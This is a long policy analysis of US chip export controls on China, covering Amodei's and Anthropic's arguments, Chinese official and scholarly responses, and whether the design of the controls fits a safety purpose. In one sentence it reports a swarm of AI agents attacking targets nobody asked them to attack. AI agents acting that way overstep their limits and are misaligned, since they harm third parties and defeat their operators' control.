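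Better algorithms let a developer train an equally good model on fewer chips. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 25,000 in a year and about 6,000 the year after. An agreement capping the number of chips would therefore constrain developers less each year unless its members kept lowering the cap, which would require them to look for ever smaller clusters.

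The idea had more public support by late 2026. An open letter signed by more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* then proposed American regulation aimed mainly at existential risk, and pointed to the group's separate plan for an international agreement. On the discussion site LessWrong, josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026) surveyed ways of checking a slowdown for readers who had never seen the academic papers. The post explains why a slowdown by one country alone would fail, and imagines governments using the verification tools together after a "warning shot", an AI accident serious enough to frighten them.

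This is a good argument for tracking chips but a weaker one for refusing to sell them. If the US refuses to sell, China will rely on chips it makes itself or smuggles in, and neither kind appears in American licensing records. The US would get better information by selling chips to China on the condition that inspectors could locate them. An agreement would also need a count of the chips inside the US, which export controls don't provide.

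Advocates of an agreement can answer that denying China chips puts pressure on it to negotiate. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the US must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. In their subtitle, they propose trading throttling for pacing. On this view, the restrictions are useful because the US could lift them in return for an agreement.

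### Democracies first

The remaining argument is about who holds power. In its 2028 paper, Anthropic reasons that the political system in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules for using it. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and those people can refuse or be too few. Powerful AI may remove that limit. It could also give whoever has it a military advantage within weeks, since an army can deploy new software much faster than new aircraft. China is the only country besides the US with well-funded laboratories trying to build the most advanced AI, and their greatest shortage is compute. Anthropic therefore argues that the US should keep the chips from them.

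Other groups that work on AI risk have made the same case to BIS. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* that control of compute was the most promising way to steer "AI power towards America and its allies and partners and away from its adversaries".

The concern about repression is well founded, because China has already used facial recognition and mass data collection against people in Xinjiang. The claim that a lead in AI would decide the balance of power is much more speculative. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, questioned it in *The Race to What?* (2026), a reply to Amodei. He asked how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances are left out of the argument. He also asked why anyone should assume that the United States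 would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

That last question is the hardest for the democracies-first argument, which assumes that the winner can control what it has built. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* raises a related objection to Amodei's proposal that democracies share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. It argues that a failure of control, or a biological weapon designed with the help of AI, would not stop at the coalition's borders.

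### Which arguments are about alignment

The table sorts the four arguments by what would happen to each if someone discovered a cheap and reliable way to make any AI system do what its operators intend.

| Argument | Main danger | If alignment were solved | Who has to accept limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead to spend on safety | Misaligned models, including American ones | Little left to spend the lead on | China, and the US for part of its lead |
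| Fewer developers | Misuse and accidents | Only the misuse half survives | Anyone to whom the US refuses chips |
| Checking an agreement | Loss of control during a race | Still useful for other AI treaties | Every country that signs |
| Democracies first | Chinese military power and repression | Becomes stronger | China |

Only the arguments about spending a lead and checking an agreement are mainly about alignment. The argument for fewer developers is partly about it. The democracies-first argument is about national security, even when a company known for safety research makes it. Solving alignment would make that argument more urgent, because a secret police force would want a perfectly obedient model.

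### Amodei's essay of January 2025

Amodei's January 2025 essay is probably the best-known defence of the controls by someone from the AI safety world. He wrote it after DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model, which led many people to conclude that the controls had failed. He thought DeepSeek's releases had made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago".

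Most of the essay is about costs. Amodei argued that DeepSeek's earlier model, V3, was roughly in line with the existing trend. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality would normally fall three- or fourfold over the relevant period, and that V3 was behind the best American models by about a factor of two on the curve that relates spending to quality. Together, he concluded, these meant that a training cost about eight times lower would have been "totally normal". Companies tend to put such savings into training better models, so spending keeps rising. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027.

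Amodei then described two possible worlds. If China can get millions of chips, the world will be bipolar, with both the US and China holding very powerful AI. In that case, he thought, China might put more of its talent and money into military uses and take "a commanding lead on the global stage". If China can't get the chips, the world will be unipolar, at least for a time, and the US and its allies might take the lead. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting the chips.

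Of the four arguments, the essay makes only the democracies-first one. Amodei doesn't mention alignment or loss of control. He expects several American companies to have the necessary chips, so he is not arguing for few developers, and he proposes no agreement that anyone would have to verify. The danger he describes is Chinese power, although "existentially" suggests human extinction to readers who know the AI safety literature. In a footnote he writes that the goal is to prevent authoritarian countries "from gaining military dominance".

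Amodei's essay and his ChinaTalk interview, which came out within weeks of each other, describe different uses for the lead. In the essay, AI systems help to build better AI systems, so that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In the interview, the leader gives up some of its lead to be more cautious. Amodei apparently held both views and chose one for each audience, or perhaps he didn't have room for both. Either way, the essay's lack of a safety argument is weak evidence about what he believed.

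In the same footnote, Amodei says that the aim is not to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine, and that "everyone should be able to benefit". He doesn't explain how people in China would get those benefits without the chips to build such systems. They might buy access from American companies, but Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, reported that since September 2025 the company had refused to provide its models to customers in China and to companies anywhere in the world with majority Chinese ownership.

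Amodei also judged the controls by a different standard from BIS. He wrote that he did not believe anyone had designed them to stop China from getting "a few tens of thousands of chips", so he did not count DeepSeek's reported stock of 50,000 as a failure. That same month, BIS explained that it had based its earlier controls on the military value of even small quantities. Having 50,000 chips in China is a serious failure if the controls are meant to keep chips out of weapons laboratories, but tolerable if they are meant to keep the United States ahead in a race that takes millions of chips.

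### What Anthropic told the government, and what Amodei says now

Anthropic's submissions to the government resemble the essay more than the interview. In March 2025, the company asked for a lower chip threshold, set by weighing smuggling against the convenience of trade, and for more money for BIS enforcement, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). The next month it commented on the Diffusion rule. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic's summary of that comment, describes the controls as essential for "national security and economic prosperity". In the comment itself, Anthropic linked "America's AI dominance" to a continued advantage in compute and wrote that the rule would let the United States set the standards for future AI technology.

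These phrases go further than most of BIS's own. BIS usually tied leadership to the armed forces, while Anthropic simply cited prosperity and dominance. The company was writing to the Trump administration and had good reason to choose words the administration liked, so the wording doesn't show that Anthropic's staff cared less about safety. But an official who read those passages would have found an argument about American power.

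Anthropic's 2028 paper of May 2026 put the danger of authoritarian AI first, but it also warned that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. It supported talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and claimed that they would go best when the US had a large lead. The paper gives little support for that claim, and a country that is far behind could just as easily put catching up before everything else.

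According to *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China*, Amodei's main fears in his July 2026 letter were again permanent military superiority and severe repression, and misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks was a secondary concern.

The September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* changed the argument more. In it, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. In January 2025 he had thought it at least possible that this process would make an American lead durable. He now wrote that the process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

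He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each frontier company, limits on the rate of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries with government support, and as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible. The proposal adds a way to make the leader use its lead to slow down, which the 2025 version of the safety argument lacked. To check compliance, he would rely first on the evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks.

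Amodei kept his position on chips. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported that in the same essay he urged policymakers to avoid selling China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation. He wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated that the US should coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

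If American companies slow down and the US lead must not shrink, China has to slow down at least as much, so a plan for American caution makes the chip controls more important. Seen from China, both countries would hold back and the US would end up with the biggest lead it could manage. The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*.

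### Advocates who doubt the controls

Some people who share Amodei's fears think the controls make the danger worse. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many contributors work on AI risk, alesziegler welcomed the Trump administration's decision to ease them. The writer argued that if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, may be close, the world needs an international pause. A pause would require trust between the US and China, and hostile measures in the field under negotiation destroy it. In the writer's view, the controls make sense only to someone who is very confident that American superintelligence would turn out well and less confident about Chinese superintelligence, and such confidence is "wholly unfounded".

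A later post by the same writer argues that the better the controls work, the harder it is to sell Washington a deal that sets an equal ceiling on AI for both countries. Because China is behind, the US would have to stop and let it catch up, or cut back its own capabilities, and a wider lead means giving up more. alesziegler wondered whether this was why the US and the Soviet Union agreed nuclear arms treaties only after the Soviet arsenal had roughly caught up.

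Supporters of the controls replied in the Forum's comments. One thought that a cooperative pause was unlikely anyway, and that without one the controls would give the US some slack to work on safety. This commenter also thought that superintelligence built in the US would probably be safer, and doubted that easing the controls without getting anything in return would make a pause more likely. alesziegler answered that the US should negotiate first, impose controls only if China refused, and openly link the controls to that refusal, as Western governments openly linked their sanctions on Russia to Ukraine. The first commenter objected that campaigners can't choose the order in which a government adopts policies, and can only push for measures that will do some good across several possible futures.

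The two sides disagree about how likely a cooperative pause is and whether easing the controls would make it more likely. Amodei is on the pessimistic side. He told ChinaTalk that, from what he had heard second-hand, the Chinese had shown little interest when the US sent a delegation to discuss AI safety, and that only compelling evidence of danger to every country would change things. Goldstein and Salib fall between the two sides, since they accept that China will reject permanent inferiority but still want to use the threat of throttling to get a deal.

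Zilan Qian made a different complaint in a post called "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". She argued that the label does harm because Americans who use it offend the Chinese researchers whose help they want, and some even assume that those researchers will help with the controls. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to her, agrees that Americans should stop expecting such help, but argues that controls and cooperation can both continue because different organisations handle them. The US government and the think tank RAND work on the controls, while groups such as METR, which tests AI models, and Concordia talk to Chinese counterparts.

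This work is less clearly divided than the reply suggests. Anthropic publishes alignment research and supports talks with Chinese experts, but it also lobbies for stricter controls. A Chinese researcher who deals with the company on safety is therefore also dealing with the controls' best-known advocate.

In January 2026 Amodei published another essay, whose proposed fixes included export controls and transparency laws, according to Quartz. Quartz also quoted his view that the US should "absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on AI, agreed with him about the controls in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, but did not think that "an aggressively adversarial framing" would lead to good outcomes.

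## How Chinese officials and analysts read the difference

AI safety advocates defend the chip controls with reasons that BIS hardly mentions in its rules. To a sceptical reader in Beijing, that difference can look like a giveaway. The sceptic's argument has four premises:

1. BIS's rules cite military threats, such as better nuclear warheads, and do not mention alignment.
2. Americans who campaign for the same rules cite catastrophe, up to and including human extinction.
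3. The controls reach the whole Chinese economy, so carmakers and universities lose access to the chips along with the army.
4. American officials say openly that they want the United States to keep its lead over China.

The sceptic concludes that Washington wants to hold China back, and that the language of safety decorates a policy of containment.

The charge of containment is strongest when each American fear is compared with what the rules do. If American officials feared only the Chinese army, they could refuse chips to the army and its suppliers and keep selling to hospitals. If they feared AI that nobody can control, they would start with the companies closest to building it, most of which are American, and would worry more about how careful a laboratory is than where it is. Instead, the rules keep the best chips from buyers all over China and leave American developers free to train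 what they like. A wish to stay ahead explains both facts, and also why BIS's reasons could shift from supercomputers to chip factories to AI models while China remained the main target.

Hardly anyone in China states this argument in full. Ministries and newspapers mostly state the last two premises and say little about AI safety advocates. Scholars who work on AI risk know the advocates well, but they tend to call American policy contradictory rather than dishonest.

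The first premise also weakens the conclusion. If BIS's rules do not mention alignment, then BIS is not using alignment as a cover for them, though the argument was available. The warnings of catastrophe come from the advocates, most of whom don't work for the government. The conclusion sounds more natural in Chinese, because *anquan* covers both national security and AI safety, and BIS's rules refer to national security throughout. But on that reading the comparison with the advocates adds little, and the charge is simply that national security is a pretext.

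Supporters of the controls have an answer to the third premise. *AI Competition*, a 2023 issue of the newsletter ChinaTalk, reprinted part of a defence by Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Allen cited researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who reviewed 21,088 Chinese military purchasing contracts from April to November 2020 and found that every purchase of AI chips specified an American product. He argued that American sellers had obeyed the earlier ban on military customers, but resellers inside China got the chips to the army anyway, so the US government had to block sales to the whole country.

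These contracts are more direct evidence than BIS gave in its preambles. They show that the army bought American AI chips, but not what share of the chips sold in China went to the army. A Chinese critic can accept that every contract is genuine and still object that the ban harms the whole economy because of what the army bought.

### What the ministries say

The Chinese government's own complaint is simpler than the four premises. In October 2022, the Foreign Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. By late 2024, official spokespeople had a formula they could apply to almost any measure. On November 28, a journalist asked He Yadong of the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) about reports that Washington was about to restrict as many as 200 Chinese chip companies. According to the official record of the press conference (MOFCOM, 2024),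 he said that China firmly opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and abusing export controls.

BIS published its rule four days later, so the ministry had rejected BIS's reasons before the public could read them. The complaint could still be right, since Chinese officials had two years of earlier rules to judge by. The timing shows that their charge of overstretching is about the series of measures and doesn't depend on how BIS justified any one of them.

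When the rule came out, the ministry called it a typical case of economic coercion and accused the United States of "saying one thing and doing another", according to China Daily's *China firmly opposes US semiconductor export control measures* (2024). The next day, four Chinese industry associations condemned the rule and encouraged Chinese companies to reconsider buying American chips. CSET's *Four Chinese Industry Associations Issue Statements Condemning U.S. Sanctions* (2024) adds that the Communist Party controls all such associations, so their statements probably reflect the leadership's concerns. BIS had just cited China's search for its own suppliers as a reason for the rule, so each side was now treating the other's reaction as proof of what it already suspected.

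The January 2025 AI Diffusion rule applied worldwide and included warnings about terrorists, so China's ministries had different arguments to answer. According to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025), the Ministry of Commerce objected that the rule would severely damage companies everywhere, including American ones. A day later Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, repeated the formula about national security and said that Washington was abusing export controls to "maliciously suppress China". He also said that AI should not become "a game for the rich countries and the wealthy", as reported in Global Times' *AI is humanity's common asset* (2025). This criticism fit the rule, which newly restricted many countries besides China, most of them not rich.

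Guo had some grounds for treating the rule as a measure against China, since BIS had cited Chinese companies that bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. But he responded to this rule about model weights in much the same words the Ministry of Commerce had used about chipmaking tools six weeks earlier.

The charge of containment fits especially well with BIS's warning to companies in May 2025 against using Ascend chips, AI processors made by China's Huawei, anywhere in the world. Refusing to sell American chips to a possible enemy is an ordinary use of export controls, but discouraging other countries from using the enemy's own chips looks much more like an attack on its industry. South China Morning Post's *Why is China fighting so hard against the US' new chip ban* described escalating Chinese protests, which analysts attributed to Beijing's growing confidence that it could outlast Washington.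 Washington answered that Huawei had probably made the chips with American technology, in breach of American rules.

Chinese officials have used similar language about measures outside BIS's chip rules. In May 2026, they accused Washington of "malicious blocking and suppression" over a bill in Congress to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, according to The Next Web's *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing*. In July, American officials accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property by distilling American models, and threatened to punish them. MOFCOM described the American motive as it had before, calling the threat "a typical form of AI hegemonism". It also called the threat a double standard, and claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too.

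China's official position treats AI safety as a real concern. In October 2023, the month BIS issued its second chip rule, President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles for international cooperation. *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025) summarises the initiative as stressing that AI development should be beneficial and calling for systems to test and evaluate risks. The initiative also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. A commentary carried by NetEase, a Chinese internet portal, takes the initiative to mean that AI governance "should not become an instrument for technological containment".

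The initiative lets Chinese officials endorse AI safety and reject the chip controls at the same time. Guo did this in January 2025, when he attacked the Diffusion rule and pointed to the initiative. China Daily quoted him calling for "openness without erecting walls". Openness also serves the interests of China, which cannot buy the chips it wants, though its position may still be sincere.

Beijing makes broad security claims of its own. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over "backdoors" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American limits. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the notice, in which the regulator said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking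 and remote shutdown technology as mature. Chinese pundits quoted by Asia Times expected similar investigations of other American chips.

The notice matters for the proposal to verify an AI agreement by tracking chips. A chip that reports its location would help inspectors, but in the Chinese regulator's view the same feature could let a rival government find Chinese data centres and switch them off.

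In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned that hostile forces could use AI to undermine the country's political system and ideology, according to *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by The Korea Times. If Washington stretches national security too far by including commercial chips, Chen does much the same by including ideology. This weakens the Chinese government's standing to complain, though the complaint could still be accurate.

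### Analysts who call security a pretext

Chinese state media accuse the United States of containment more freely than the ministries do, and they give more reasons. Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) appeared on March 27, a day after the United States added 80 companies, more than 50 of them based in China, to an export control list. The column says that "Washington's logic is simple: China must not lead." It claims that whenever China makes a technological breakthrough, Americans discover a threat and then impose restrictions, and it cites electric cars and batteries as earlier cases.

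Cars suit the column's argument because the military case for keeping out a Chinese hatchback is much harder to make than the case for withholding a chip. The pattern fits the chip controls less well, because BIS issued its first rule in October 2022, when Chinese AI developers were clearly behind and more than two years before DeepSeek's success alarmed American companies. BIS was acting on what China might do later, not panicking at being overtaken, though its policy may still be containment.

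The column takes its explanation from Lü Xiang, a research fellow at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a large state research institution. He described the United States as "in a state of panic over China's AI development" and predicted that the blockade would push Chinese companies to do more of their own research. Neither he nor the columnist discusses AI safety advocates.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes it easy to leave out the AI safety arguments. In July 2025 an opinion piece in the Chinese-language edition of Global Times (2025) attacked the White House's new AI plan, which included tighter chip controls, as a dream of keeping AI hegemony by blocking technology. It cited American media for the view that an emphasis on closed models and "so-called *anquan*" would make the United States lose its lead. The writer could dismiss both meanings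 with one word, whereas an English writer would have had to choose between "safety" and "security".

Some Chinese accounts of the controls use neither word. ChinaTalk's 2023 issue also included a translation of an essay by Boss Dai, a popular technology writer on the social media platform WeChat, whose views the newsletter's editor considered middle-of-the-road for the Chinese technology sector. Boss Dai wrote that China had missed the industrial revolution of steam because of its isolation and that of electricity because of the turmoil of the late Qing dynasty, and that politics had held back its progress in computers. He called AI the next revolution and wrote that China "must not be left behind this time". He compared silicon wafers to steel and oil, and noted that the United States had embargoed both before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

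Boss Dai's essay helps explain why the breadth of the controls matters so much in China. To someone who sees AI as an industrial revolution, denying China the main input will hold back the whole country, even if the official reason, such as concern about hypersonic missiles, is sincere. The essay says little about what American officials wanted, but it gives a serious reason for calling the result containment.

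### Chinese reactions to Amodei and Anthropic

Amodei's January 2025 essay on DeepSeek made him unpopular with many people in Chinese AI. *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, a commentary of uncertain authorship, claims that many Chinese practitioners publicly said they had lost their basic respect for him and Anthropic. The commentary circulated in at least two English versions. One compares the effect of Amodei's essay to that of a "declaration of war", while the version on Coinlive says "manifesto", which suggests that both were translated from the same Chinese text.

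The commentator saw "a hint of hypocrisy" in Amodei wanting a unipolar world only months after he had written about using AI to reduce disease and poverty and to promote peace. The commentator also thought Amodei had contradicted himself. Amodei had mentioned reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 advanced chips to cast doubt on how cheaply it worked, but then insisted that the controls were not failing.

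The first charge is stronger, because Amodei did not explain in his essay how people in China would share in the benefits of AI. The second is weaker than it looks, because he was judging the controls by whether they kept millions of chips from China.

The commentator argued that Amodei had a business motive. Anthropic had not yet released a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, and DeepSeek had just released a good one at a fraction of the price, so Amodei had to belittle it. Commercial self-interest became the standard Chinese explanation of Anthropic's politics. When the company published its *2028* paper in May 2026, Tang and Hu (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* that the company's "well-crafted statements" were essentially meant to protect its own commercial interests.

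In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) argued that Anthropic wanted to look superior by belittling Chinese companies, weaken its competitors, and gain sales abroad with the US government's help. The reporters noted that Anthropic had advertised jobs for geopolitical analysts at up to $295,000 a year, and cited a comparison in which Anthropic's models cost dozens of times more than DeepSeek's. They called the company's advice to Washington on China "clearly outside its lane".

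Anthropic has an interest in weaker Chinese competition. But it has also turned away Chinese-owned customers since September 2025, which costs it sales, so profit doesn't explain everything it does. The commercial explanation also gives little support to the charge of containment. If Amodei warns about AI to sell more of Anthropic's, his warnings are evidence of the company's motives and only weak evidence of why BIS wrote its rules.

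Researchers at CGAIG, an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, have made the commercial case more carefully. Their paper *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) examines Anthropic's June 2026 proposal that leading laboratories worldwide should be able to slow down together. Three days earlier, the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of about $965 billion. The researchers argued that a company's data on dangerous progress also advertise its technical lead to investors. They pointed out that Amodei did not sign a 2023 open letter calling for a pause. He later wrote that slowing down had made little sense at the time.

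Their criticism of Anthropic's military policy is harder to answer. The company refuses to let the US government use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The researchers wrote that if safety were a universal principle, these restrictions would logically extend to more high-risk military uses. They cited a press report that Anthropic had sent engineers to help the US National Security Agency with offensive cyber operations. A Chinese reader can reasonably ask whose safety the company has in mind, although a company may want to prevent loss of control over AI everywhere and still side with its own country in a conflict.

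In February 2026 Anthropic's restrictions on the use of Claude led to an open quarrel with the Pentagon, which wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and his defence secretary called it a supply chain risk, a label Washington had previously used only for foreign adversaries. *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reported that the most obvious response on Chinese social media was irony. Days earlier, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of distilling its models on an industrial scale. The article observed that the company now seemed "too woke to be trusted" in Washington and "the most hawkish AI company" in Beijing.

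The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* surveyed Chinese commentary on the dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration. Several commentators argued that Anthropic's own success had hurt it, because it had helped to present AI as a matter of national security and the state had then claimed control of it. The researcher Gao Lingyun said that "so-called 'national security' has become a political tool" for making companies serve the government's interests. *Anthropic and the Trump Administration in Direct Confrontation*, by Yao and Li (2026) at Fudan, treated the dispute as a struggle over who gets to define AI safety.

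Gao's point supports the ministries' complaint that Washington stretches national security, but not the claim that the purpose is to contain China. In June the Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using two of its newest models, and the company withdrew the models for everyone. If American officials stretch national security to cover a company in San Francisco, they do so at least partly out of general habit.

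The Chinese government responded to Amodei's September 2026 essay, which called for slowing AI development while keeping the chip controls. Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper that often uses words a ministry avoids, was harsher and called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) attributed criticism of the essay to the Commerce Ministry, but the Associated Press identified Guo's ministry as the Foreign Ministry and attributed the Cold War comparison to the Global Times.

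### Scholars who accept the risk and object to the controls

A smaller number of influential Chinese experts share many of the Western advocates' fears. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, recalled that Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, asked for the Chinese view of AI safety at a 2019 discussion in Beijing. She told him that people could probably keep AI under control if the United States and China worked together with the rest of humanity. But if the two countries used advanced AI against each other, she said, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

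In February 2025, Fu described two levels of Chinese concern about AI safety: the risks of today's applications, and the risks of future AI along with the need for countries to cooperate on them. She proposed geopolitical interference as a third level, writing that consistent American efforts to block China's technological progress were "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation". Her argument reverses the usual American one by treating the effort to slow China as a safety problem. It is coherent, but she did not ask whether some restrictions might reduce other dangers, such as misuse.

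Fu is also a leading figure in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched that same month as a counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. Its leaders also include Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association's main job was to represent China in international discussions and that it did not seem equipped to test powerful models at home. The association shows that people close to the Chinese government take catastrophic risk seriously enough to organise around it, though its international role also makes it useful for diplomacy.

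Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has written about the problem most often. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), she reported that Chinese and American experts were still meeting unofficially to discuss loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that many on both sides had similar fears. She observed that Washington increasingly justified export controls on national security grounds, and asked it not to view every part of AI governance through "the framework of technological containment".

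In August, Xiao (2026) took up the subject again in the American magazine *Foreign Policy*, in an article titled *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust"). She found contradictions on both sides. Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while it expanded sanctions and export controls. Beijing asked for serious technical talks but had not publicly set out what it wanted from them. She also listed Chinese actions that added to the mistrust, including a claim in a government database that Claude contained a backdoor, after which the technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

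By writing of "contradictions", Xiao treats the American safety concern as real and thinks the controls get in its way. If the concern were only a cover, there would be no contradiction, because the controls would fit the government's real aim. The Global Times objects to the same rules but takes a different position. Xiao's view is close to that of Western advocates who want to ease the controls for the sake of a cooperative pause.

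### Who compares the two sets of reasons

A full comparison of the advocates' reasons with BIS's text is very hard to find in Chinese official or academic writing. A few authors come close, but they compare other things.

In the CGAIG article *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui discuss a June 2026 essay in which Amodei proposed compulsory testing of powerful models, a coalition of democracies and tighter chip controls. They think compulsory tests would burden small competitors much more than Anthropic, which already carries out such tests. They read the coalition and the chip controls as an attempt to repair the company's relations with the Trump administration by adopting its strategic aims. They allow that safety claims and commercial interests "can reinforce each other", a more generous view than the newspapers took.

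Yao and Guo compare a company's safety arguments with its interests and with government strategy, but leave out BIS's preambles. Their reading implies that the safety advocate was moving towards the government's position. If so, the government already had its own reasons and did not need his. That is nearly the opposite of the claim that officials borrowed the language of safety to hide their aims.

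The Global Times has compared American positions on AI. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium on AI would cost the United States its competitive edge over China. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted AI companies to be accountable for what they built but thought it important to stay ahead of China. Amodei wanted to slow down. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, cited Chinese experts who said all three positions followed the same logic of containing China's AI development and preserving American hegemony.

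The experts were right that all three men wanted the United States to stay in front. But their theory would fit any American policy, because it counts both speeding up AI and slowing it down as attempts to contain China. It also overlooks a real dispute. On the day Guo criticised Amodei, Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Bill Drexel had already written in ChinaTalk's 2023 issue that AI safety enthusiasts tended to play down competition with China, and that many policymakers found them hopelessly naive.

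Xiao comes closest to describing how safety and containment might have become linked. She wrote *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* in April 2026, when American companies were complaining about Chinese distillation. Over several years, she wrote, Washington's main focus had moved from AI safety to strategic competition, and its talk of safety was "increasingly fused with national security considerations". She suggested that a narrowing gap between American and Chinese models had made Washington anxious. Keeping a lead no longer seemed enough, she wrote, and "slowing competitors is becoming an equally important objective". She feared that security arguments would become "tools of exclusion".

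This claim of a change over time describes American AI policy in general better than it describes the chip rules. Trump did revoke Biden's order on AI safety, but BIS's chip rules had been a security policy from the start.

Her claim about slowing competitors has better support than she gave it. She named no official who held that aim, but she could have quoted BIS, whose *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced rules "designed to further impair" China's ability to make advanced chips. As usual, BIS tied this aim to China's military. The intention to slow a Chinese industry was therefore openly declared, and the remaining disagreement is over whether that was the goal or only a means of weakening China's military.

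## Whether the design of the controls fits a safety purpose

The preambles don't settle whether slowing Chinese chipmaking was a goal or only a means, because officials choose how to describe their motives. The design of the controls gives further evidence. Officials have to decide which chips need a licence, who may buy them and what would end the restriction, and they would choose differently if they only wanted to stop missile design than if they feared uncontrollable AI or wanted a poorer China.

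### What each purpose would require

A weapons laboratory can do useful work with few chips. Officials with a purely military purpose would therefore set a low threshold and apply it to the armed forces and their suppliers. They would let allies buy freely, inspect buyers and lift the restriction for anyone who could prove a civilian use.

Officials worried about catastrophic AI risk would care more about how much computing power a developer can gather and how careful it is than about where it is based. They would limit a careless laboratory in California as readily as one in Hangzhou, and would relax the limits for developers that passed safety tests. They would also offer to open AI development in their own country to inspection, since no rival will slow down on trust alone. If they feared only misuse, they might settle for keeping large clusters and model weights away from hostile or careless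 people.

Officials who wanted to hold back China's economy would restrict whatever its industries need but cannot make, including chips with no connection to AI or weapons. They would press allies to impose the same restrictions, and they would have no reason to say when the restrictions would be lifted.

| Design feature | To prevent military use | To reduce catastrophic AI risk | To hold back China's economy | What the rules do |
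|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Armed forces, weapons laboratories, their suppliers | Any developer near the frontier, judged by its safeguards | Every industry that needs computing | All buyers in China and Chinese-owned firms abroad; mainly data-centre AI chips and chipmaking tools |
| Thresholds | Low, since weapons work needs few chips | Total computing power per developer | Anything China cannot make | Speed and density of each chip; some limits on quantity in 2025 and 2026 |
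| Allies and US developers | Free supply, with checks on resale | Same limits as everyone | Free supply, with pressure to refuse China | No limit on US developers at home; free supply to 18 allies in the 2025 rule |
| Conditions for lifting | Proof of civilian use | Safety standards met, or a treaty | None while China is a rival | None for China as a whole; case-by-case licences for some chips since 2026 |
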